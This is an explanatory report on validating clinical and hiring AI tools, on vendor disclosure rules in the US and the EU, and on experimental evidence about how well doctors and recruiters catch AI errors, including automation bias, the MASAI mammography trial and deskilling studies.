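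Patients developed sepsis in 7 per cent of the stays. The researchers measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.63, while Epic had given its customers figures between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model could have most helped the patients it flagged whom clinicians had not treated in time, and they made up 7 per cent of the sepsis cases.

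Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The results came from one health system, and another might have got better ones, but a hospital could not have known what to expect without doing the test. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals first train it on their own patients' data.

A local test can also mislead if it counts predictions that come too late. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic model again at Michigan. The model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the test included scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62 per cent for scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for scores before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders that test already suspects an infection,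 so much of the model's apparent skill may have come from detecting what doctors were doing.

### How a hospital can check a tool

A hospital checking software that flags brain bleeds should first read the instructions to see how the developer tested it. If the developer tested it on adults, using certain scanners, a children's hospital or a hospital with other scanners has reason for caution. Next, the hospital runs the tool on stored scans and compares its flags with the radiologists' final reports. A second radiologist should settle disagreements, because sometimes the report is wrong and the software is right. The reports must date from before the hospital began using the tool, because seeing a flag may influence a radiologist's report and make the tool look more accurate than it is.

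Shadow deployment can then reveal faults that tests on stored scans cannot, such as scans from one emergency room never reaching the software. Staff training comes before the output goes live and should cover local error rates as well as how to use the software. A radiologist at Hospital B who knows that only one flag in seven is correct can treat a flag as a reason to read the scan sooner, not as a diagnosis.

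After launch, a hospital can most easily monitor how often the tool flags a scan, because nobody has to establish the right answer for each one. In the example above, the tool flags 17 per cent of patients at Hospital A and 11 per cent at Hospital B. If the rate at either hospital suddenly moved to the other's level, the patients, the scanner or the software could have changed, and the hospital should find out which. But the rate can stay level while the tool flags the wrong patients, so the hospital also needs to review a sample of cases, including scans the tool did not flag.

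A hospital also has to decide in advance who can switch off an AI triage tool, including overnight. Any radiologist can disregard a single flag, but taking the tool out of the reading queue affects the whole department, because staff then have to prioritize urgent scans another way. A hospital that has let its old method lapse will be reluctant to switch the tool off.

### How many hospitals test their tools

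*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey. Of these hospitals, 65 per cent used predictive models, and 79 per cent of those users had models from their health-record supplier. Among the users, 61 per cent had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had higher operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models.

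*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025), from the federal health department's technology office, reports the following year's survey. The share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71 per cent. Of those hospitals, 82 per cent reported evaluating models for accuracy, 74 per cent for bias, and 79 per cent after deployment.

That is a large improvement for a single year, and probably too large to take at face value. Hospitals described their own practice in both surveys, and an evaluation could be anything from a careful study to a quick, informal check. Neither survey establishes how good the tests were or whether a bad result led anyone to withdraw a model. The pattern in the *Health Affairs* study is more informative, because the hospitals with the least money and technical staff test the least, and their patients often differ most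 from those in a developer's data.

### What American vendors have to disclose

A hospital can plan a better test if it knows how the developer built and tested the model. From January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 required suppliers of certified health-record software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied as part of that software. These included the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, input data, measures of accuracy and fairness, and plans for updates.

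The rule had two large gaps. It did not cover companies that sold scan software separately from a certified record system. For some of the most useful items, such as tests on outside data, a supplier could comply by stating that it had no information, though the hospital would then at least learn that nobody had done the test.

In December 2025 the health department proposed to remove the label requirement in a deregulatory rule, HTI-5. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents practice managers, objected that the proposal would affect practices' access to consistent information about how developers build and validate these tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Without the requirement, each hospital has to negotiate for this information in its contract. A large hospital system may well get it, but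 a practice with four doctors has little leverage over its records supplier.

A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. This voluntary guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal governance, ask vendors how they tested a tool and for which populations, train staff, and monitor tools more closely where the risk to patients is greater. The two bodies planned to add detailed playbooks and an optional certification. Hospitals tend to take an accreditor's advice seriously even when it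 is optional, but this guidance leaves each hospital to decide how accurate a tool must be.

### The EU's chain of duties

The EU's AI Act links the developer's disclosures to the operator's checks more directly than any American rule. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the duties start in December 2027 and run in this order:

- **Article 13: the developer explains.** The tool must come with instructions that cover its purpose, its expected accuracy, foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect its logs. The developer must add performance figures for particular groups and information about the training data only "when appropriate", which gives it some room to leave them out.
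- **Article 14: the developer makes oversight possible.** A person must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The developer can build safeguards into the product, identify measures for the operator to carry out, or do both.
- **Article 26(1) to (3): the operator acts on the instructions.** The employer must take appropriate measures to use the tool as instructed. It must give the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
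- **Article 26(4): the operator looks after its inputs.** The data it controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.
- **Article 26(5): the operator monitors and stops.** If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

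Nothing in this chain expressly requires an employer to run a local validation study. Article 26(5) requires employers to monitor a tool on the basis of the developer's instructions, so an employer whose developer asks for little monitoring can technically comply by doing little. An employer that wants to know whether a tool suits its own applicants will often have to do more than the Act requires.

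Article 27 also requires some operators to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using a system, they must describe how they will use it, who could be harmed, how staff will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain users of credit and insurance tools. An ordinary private employer is exempt. The article applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, so a public hospital must assess software that ranks applicants for its nursing jobs. It has no such duty for software that looks for bleeding in patients' brains, because that falls under the product rules in Annex I.

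### Can an operator ignore the developer's oversight measures?

The Act can be read as letting operators ignore the measures that developers identify. Article 14 addresses developers and does not require operators to carry out those measures, and Article 26(3) protects the operator's freedom to organise its own resources and activities. On this reading, an employer could receive a list of recommended checks and carry out none of them.

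Operators of high-risk AI systems must carry out the human oversight measures that the provider specifies. Article 13 of the EU AI Act makes these measures part of the instructions, and Article 26(1) obliges operators to follow the instructions. Article 26(3) leaves operators free to organise their own resources and activities for the purpose of "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". An employer can therefore choose which recruiter does a check and on which day, but it can't drop the check. A breach of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

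The sceptical reading is the better prediction. If the instructions only require recruiters to "review scores critically", an employer can claim compliance whatever its recruiters did, whereas an inspector could check a requirement to read 20 low-ranked applications in full each week. The developer chooses the wording and has a reason to keep it vague, because a demanding list of checks makes its product look expensive to use.

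*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's oversight provisions are ill-suited to agents, AI systems designed to carry out long tasks with little supervision. It also argues that duties based on developers' disclosures do not adequately deal with responsibility split among many parties. A hiring agent might search for candidates overnight, message them and screen the replies. In the morning, the recruiter would see a shortlist but none of the hundreds of choices behind it. This agent would count as high-risk because it selects job candidates. But as the paper points out, not all agents are high-risk, and operators of those that are not have no duties under Article 26.

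### The robotaxi company and the employer

A robotaxi company that developed its own driving system doesn't have to ask anyone for the training data or the logs. Waymo validates its system locally when it enters a new city. It maps the streets, drives there with safety drivers, and looks for differences from places it already knows. It usually carries its own employees without a safety driver before it opens the service to the public.

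Each day, a fleet operator has to check that the sensors are clean and calibrated and that each car has the right software. It can give this work to another company. In Austin, Uber manages cleaning, repairs and depots for Waymo's cars, while Waymo remains responsible for the driving system. The authority to stop the cars is unusually strong, since one company can take a whole city's fleet off the road. Waymo did this in San Francisco during a large power cut in December 2025, after cars had stalled at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

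No separate customer checks Waymo's cars, and the company can miss things that outsiders see. In 2025, the Austin school district's cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

An employer that uses an AI hiring tool may depend on two other companies for technical information about it, the one that built the tool and the one that owns the model inside it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff on a hypothetical tool built around another company's general-purpose model. The tool extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, turns them into numbers it can compare, scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. The company that builds such a tool may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's owner. An open model only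 partly solves this, because a company that downloads it may still be unable to explain why one CV scored higher than another.

The employer writes the job description, decides which qualifications to require and sets the cut-off score, all of which affect who gets an interview. Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, has argued in court that its customers make the hiring decisions. An employer that demands five years of unbroken experience may screen out many parents who took time off, even if the model works as the developer promised. The developer cannot test for this in advance because it doesn't know what each customer will require.

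The employer can learn much about the tool without seeing inside the model. It can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or a career break and compare the scores. It can also have recruiters read a random sample of the applications the tool rejected. Suppose the tool shortlists 50 of 1,000 applicants. Recruiters read 100 of the other 950 without seeing the scores, and would have invited 5 of them to interview. That suggests the tool passed over about 48 people the recruiters would have invited, almost as many as it shortlisted. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, and it compares the tool with recruiters' opinions, which have their own biases. But the reading takes perhaps a day or two, which most employers could spare for a tool they use every week.

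Some employers, at least in the United States, may prefer not to test their hiring tools for bias, because a written finding that a tool disadvantages older applicants could become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Who should evaluate generative devices: the dispute of October 2026

Comments on the FDA's discussion paper about generative AI devices were due on 19 October 2026. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that healthcare provider groups used their comments to ask the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products. The groups argued that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reported that the American Telemedicine Association's lobbying arm also called for manufacturer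 accountability.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) had made a fuller version of the argument ten months earlier. The association wrote that hospitals assess their tools but struggle to find flaws in "black box" models, and that some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor their tools at all. It wanted the FDA to set standards for vendors, with performance measures, thresholds that trigger further evaluation, and a duty to keep users informed. It would also be wasteful for each of the association's nearly 5,000 members to discover the same defect separately.

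In the same letter, however, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA not to apply these standards to decision-support software that the law already exempts from device rules. No regulator examines that software before sale. If vendors don't have to monitor it afterwards either, only the hospital can, and the association's own account of its members' resources suggests that some hospitals aren't able to.

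Developers did not deny that they should test their products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, developers of general-purpose models and health systems, asked in its comments for tests of specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to refer someone, instead of broad claims of clinical competence. It also wanted industry and standards bodies to help write the tests. The Consumer Technology Association had told the FDA in an earlier letter that few protocols existed for deciding who should monitor generative tools after release. It preferred frameworks that developers, hospitals and the agency would draw up together, and it warned against burdensome mandates.

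The Chamber also asked the FDA, when judging a product's risk, to consider whether a person reviews its output before a clinical decision and how qualified that person is. This request is less conspicuous but matters more for hospitals. It is reasonable in principle, since a draft that a specialist checks is less dangerous than an instruction sent straight to a patient. But, as with the decision-support exemption, the developer would face lighter requirements because of work done by the hospital's staff, and the developer has little control over how much time the hospital gives them.

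The best argument against leaving evaluation to developers is that some of the relevant facts are available only at the hospital. A developer doesn't know whether half the flags arrive during a shift with one radiologist, or whether nurses have learned to dismiss the alerts. It may never learn what happened to the patients. The right comparison can also vary by location. Pennic describes the telemedicine lobby's argument that the FDA should judge a tool against the care patients would realistically get without it, which in some rural areas means months of waiting or no care. By that standard, the same chatbot could be clearly better than the alternative in one county and worse in another that has a good clinic nearby.

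Developers' advantage is that they can compare sites. A fall in accuracy at one hospital probably has a local cause, but if accuracy falls at 200 hospitals the week after an update, the update is the likely cause. A single hospital could not establish this from its own data.

A speaker for the American Medical Association said on a panel covered by Medical Economics that liability should rest with whoever can best manage the risk of poor performance. That principle only partly supports the provider groups when applied to evaluation. The developer is better placed to find defects in the model, and should probably also supply the test procedure, the pass marks and warnings about changes. The hospital has to supply the cases and monitor how its staff use the results.

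Small hospitals would struggle even with that share. Pooling cases would help, and the American College of Radiology already runs a registry, Assess-AI, that lets hospitals compare how their imaging tools perform. The American Hospital Association asked federal agencies to consider grants and technical assistance. It wrote that many hospitals without the staff to monitor AI tools have so far not used them. Their patients avoid the tools' errors but also miss any benefits.

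## How well clinicians and recruiters catch a system's errors

A hospital or an employer that has tested a tool knows roughly how often it is wrong, but how many of those errors reach patients or applicants depends on the person who reviews the output. The law can require an operator to assign a reviewer, but that doesn't ensure that the reviewer catches many errors. In experiments, reviewers often both accept wrong outputs and overturn correct ones. The best results so far come from breast screening in Sweden, where researchers tested a way of sharing the work between software and radiologists.

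### Review as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem. Psychologists use the theory to study tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. For someone reviewing an AI system, the signal is an error, and two rates describe how well the reviewer does:

- The hit rate, *H*, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns.
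- The false-override rate, *F*, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns.

The two rates combine into one measure of how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who overturns half the wrong outputs and half the correct ones has a *d′* of zero, meaning they tell the two apart no better than chance.

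Suppose a tool answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the errors but also overturns 15 per cent of the correct answers. This reviewer's *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.04), or about 1.29, which is well above chance. But the number of errors after review is:

100 × 0.40 + 900 × 0.15 = 40 + 135 = 175

The tool alone would have made 100 errors. The reviewer has some skill, but the tool's correct answers, which the reviewer can wrongly overrule, outnumber its errors nine to one.

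Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil. Here that means 100*H* must be larger than 900*F*, so with a hit rate of 60 per cent the false-override rate has to stay below 6.7 per cent. If *e* is the tool's error rate, the general condition is:

*F* < *H* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

The limit gets tighter as the tool gets better:

| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected at a 60% hit rate | Break-even false-override rate |
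|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 25.7% |
| 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

Telling the reviewer to override less readily lowers both rates but leaves *d′* unchanged, so it helps only a little. Under the theory's usual assumptions (two normal curves of equal width), this reviewer could at best catch about 14 of the 100 errors and spoil about 8 correct answers, which leaves 94 errors. Halving the errors would take a *d′* of about 2.5, which a reviewer can reach only with better information or more skill.

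The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but in medicine they are seldom equally harmful. A missed brain bleed usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look. In the example, the review would still be worthwhile if the errors it removed were on average more than 2.25 times as harmful as those it introduced. The calculation also assumes that overturning a wrong answer produces the right one. This is true of a yes-or-no question but not of a ranked list, where a recruiter can replace one bad choice with another.

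### Two hiring experiments

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations that use AI to screen applicants said they rejected nobody without human review. Two large experiments have tested whether such review removes a tool's bias. In both, biased advice led participants to make biased choices, although they followed it closely in one experiment and only loosely in the other.

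In 2023, the European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment on human oversight of AI-supported hiring and lending decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the hiring version, applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and their score stood in for job performance. In the lending version, they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained models on these results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

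The researchers then asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 saw a fair model's grades and 477 saw a generic model's grades. They earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. The researchers told those who saw grades what their model took into account, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

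Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the professionals who used them discriminated against women and Italians. They were no less likely to follow a generic model than a fair one, so the warning doesn't seem to have made them more selective.

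The reviewers did not follow either kind of model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the model's advice. In signal detection terms, they often overrode the models and had little ability to tell good advice from bad. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and conclude that people overrode the fair models to suit their own preferences. Their statistics only partly support that conclusion, because those preferences influenced choices just as much without AI.

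Adding up numbers for five minutes is a poor stand-in for a job, and the professionals saw only a few facts about each applicant. The models were also small, and the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. The most important finding for oversight is that experienced professionals let a biased model change whom they chose, even with money at stake and an explicit warning. That finding probably holds despite these limits.

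*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people copied the AI much more closely. The 528 participants came from a US online panel and were not professional recruiters. In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the CVs belonged to white men, two to equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one to a man without the right qualifications.

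The first round had no AI. In the other three, a simulated AI recommended candidates with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed them to favour the other group. This table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager. "Favouring" white candidates means choosing two of them and one from the other group.

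| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still strongly influenced by them. In this group, severe AI bias against white candidates cut the chance of favouring those candidates by about 45 percentage points. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing made choices that were up to 13 points less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

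Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the university that people accept an AI's biases unless the bias is obvious. The table suggests that they accept even obvious bias, since nine in ten followed the AI when it recommended every white candidate and nobody else. But each participant saw severe bias only once, and one lopsided shortlist doesn't prove that an AI is biased. The four main candidates were also equally qualified, so the experiment shows that people use an AI's recommendation to break a tie, but not how often they would pass over a better candidate on an AI's recommendation. Wilson and colleagues also had to discard about a third of the rounds, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of a mistake in the simulated recommendations.

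This probably explains much of the difference between the experiments. The European professionals compared applicants who really differed, were paid for good choices, and had written down their preferences before seeing any advice. The Americans had four minutes, and the CVs gave them no reason to prefer any applicant.

### A tested division of labour in breast screening

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist then read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. These radiologists could also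 see the software's findings as they read.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results in *The Lancet*. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, sets them beside the trial's earlier analyses:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
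|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The difference in interval cancers (cancers found between screenings) could be due to chance, but the trial aimed to show that the AI arrangement was no worse on this measure, and it succeeded.

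Some of the gain in sensitivity may not benefit patients. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. Finding the remaining extra cancers was useful if doctors would otherwise have found them a round later, but not if they would never have caused trouble. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, and it covered only one country's programme and one software product.

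MASAI compared two complete arrangements, so it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the software, but that result is more useful to a hospital deciding what to adopt. The second radiologist's time goes to the examinations most likely to show cancer. In the comparison of software versions, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87 per cent of the cancers found at screening. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have checked the other 13 per cent. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent, so a software update can change how many cancers depend on a single radiologist even if the hospital keeps the same rules.

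*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* contrasts this with ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. If the AI's risk score passed a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had been concerned. This also did better than conventional reading, but it loses most of the time saving because two radiologists still read every examination.

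### What wrong advice does to doctors

A radiologist who reads alone and sees that the software found nothing may look less carefully. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while a device tracked their eyes.

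In the 14 cases where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the software and 39 per cent with it. Their eyes also settled on the images slightly less often when they used the software. Software that fails to flag a cancer can therefore do more harm than no software, because the absence of a flag reassures the reader.

False alarms had the opposite effect. In another 14 cases the software flagged something in a woman without cancer, and the readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these cases with AI, compared with 21 per cent without it. So they weren't simply obeying the prompts, and perhaps a mark on the image gave them something specific to examine and dismiss. That takes time, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that cases with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read, against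 25 with none. All ten readers worked without AI first, so some of the changes could also come from seeing the cases a second time.

The drop from 71 to 39 per cent is compatible with MASAI's results. The software had missed a cancer in nearly a quarter of Taib's cases, but in ordinary screening fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so such misses are much rarer. Radiologists in MASAI may well have done worse than usual on cancers with low scores, but any such loss was evidently too small to cancel the gains elsewhere.

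Wrong advice can be even more damaging. Sánchez recounts a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly when researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a human expert, so the weakness isn't specific to AI.

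Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course on language models that included this training. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. One group received the recommendations unaltered, and the other received them with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done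 worse.

In a later study by the same group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 trained doctors worked through six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a numerical rating based on the opinions of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

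The traffic light in effect gave the doctors a second opinion on which outputs to distrust, and that kind of information can raise *d′*. It may work less well outside the experiment, because the researchers had planted the errors, and other models will probably catch those more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

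Doctors also reject good advice, or fail to get it in the first place. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't measure why access made so little difference. The doctors may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the problem is more pressing with newer models because the break-even rate for overriding them is lower.

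### Whether unaided skill declines

A doctor can catch what the software misses only if they can find the disease without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published the first direct evidence that routine use of AI might erode this ability. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight growths during colonoscopy. The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can turn into cancer.

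Sánchez reports that doctors working without the AI software found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The study was observational and had no comparison group that never got the software. The mix of patients examined without it may have changed once it was available for others, and three months on either side is a short period.

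Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, before, during and after a period with detection software. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
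|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group improved while the software was on. Once it was off, their rate was about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once the software is gone. That would not help a hospital that keeps its software on for most patients and relies on the same doctors when it fails. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline in spotting them. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no benefit from the software, which may mean they never relied on it enough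 to lose skill. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes a modest change hard to detect.

Sánchez proposes that departments regularly measure how well their doctors perform without AI. Nobody yet knows how often they would need to do this or how large a drop in performance should cause concern.

### Why the results differ

Much of the variation comes from how often the AI is wrong. Its advice was wrong in 30 per cent of Dratsch's later cases, 47 per cent of Taib's and half of those in the altered arm of the Pakistani trials. Researchers use such high error rates because waiting for natural errors would take thousands of cases. The experiments therefore show that reviewers can be misled, but the size of the effect in ordinary work remains unknown. The effect per error could be larger there, since a reviewer who has seen a tool be right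 200 times in a row has good reason to relax, but there would also be far fewer errors.

Having more time can help people catch a system's errors, but it doesn't ensure that they will. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate, which is realistic for CV screening but too short for much independent thought. The Pakistani doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, and wrong advice still misled them. Sánchez suggests that the deciding factor is how much effort checking takes. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot. To check a proposed diagnosis properly, a doctor has to do much of the reasoning needed to reach one alone, so the advice helps little. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why AI has helped in breast screening and not in Goh's written cases.

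Reviewers also catch more of the AI's misses if they haven't yet seen its answer, at least in Taib's experiment. Forming an independent judgement first need not take much extra time. Most of the time saved in MASAI came from dropping the second radiologist for examinations with low scores, and the first radiologist still read every examination. Hiding the software's result until that radiologist had recorded an opinion would keep much of the saving. MASAI did not test this variant, so it still needs a trial. The outlook is worse for CV screening, because a recruiter who reads every application before seeing the ranking has already done the work that the employer bought the tool to avoid.

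Reviewers can learn when to trust a tool only if they find out when it was wrong. Radiologists get some feedback from biopsies, and later from cancers that appear between screenings, but recruiters get almost none on the people they reject. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants, professionals complained that they had no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

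A reviewer who spots a problem may still let it through. The professionals in those interviews saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they put the company first. A radiologist signs the report and is used to disagreeing with colleagues about images, but a junior recruiter who thinks the ranking is unfair has to tell a manager that the company's new software is discriminating. Reluctance to have that conversation may partly explain a low hit rate in hiring.

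### Does requiring human review legitimise bad systems?

The policy researcher Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that requiring oversight lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms they would otherwise struggle to justify. If the system harms someone, the official who approved the output takes the blame, while those who chose the system can cite the human review as a safeguard. Green wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

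Green was writing about government, but the argument also applies to an employer that answers complaints about a biased ranking tool by saying that a recruiter makes the final decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly warned that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, raises the question of whether oversight might lead people to place unwarranted trust in an AI system.

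The evidence against human review is mostly evidence against badly designed review. A recruiter with a minute per CV and no figures on the tool's past errors lacks the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues say an effective overseer needs. In MASAI, researchers designed and then tested a division of work between AI and radiologists. Patients did at least as well, and radiologists had far less to read. The traffic-light trial suggests that a small change to the display can also help.

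This reply works only if somebody measures how well reviewers catch errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that standards for testing compliance with the AI Act's oversight requirements are still in development. The number of overrides is a poor measure, though it is easy to collect. If a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer overrides 60 outputs, the reviewer may have fixed 60 errors, leaving 40, or spoiled 60 correct answers, leaving 160 errors. Sánchez makes a similar point about very low override rates, which could mean that reviewers approve everything or that the tool is good.

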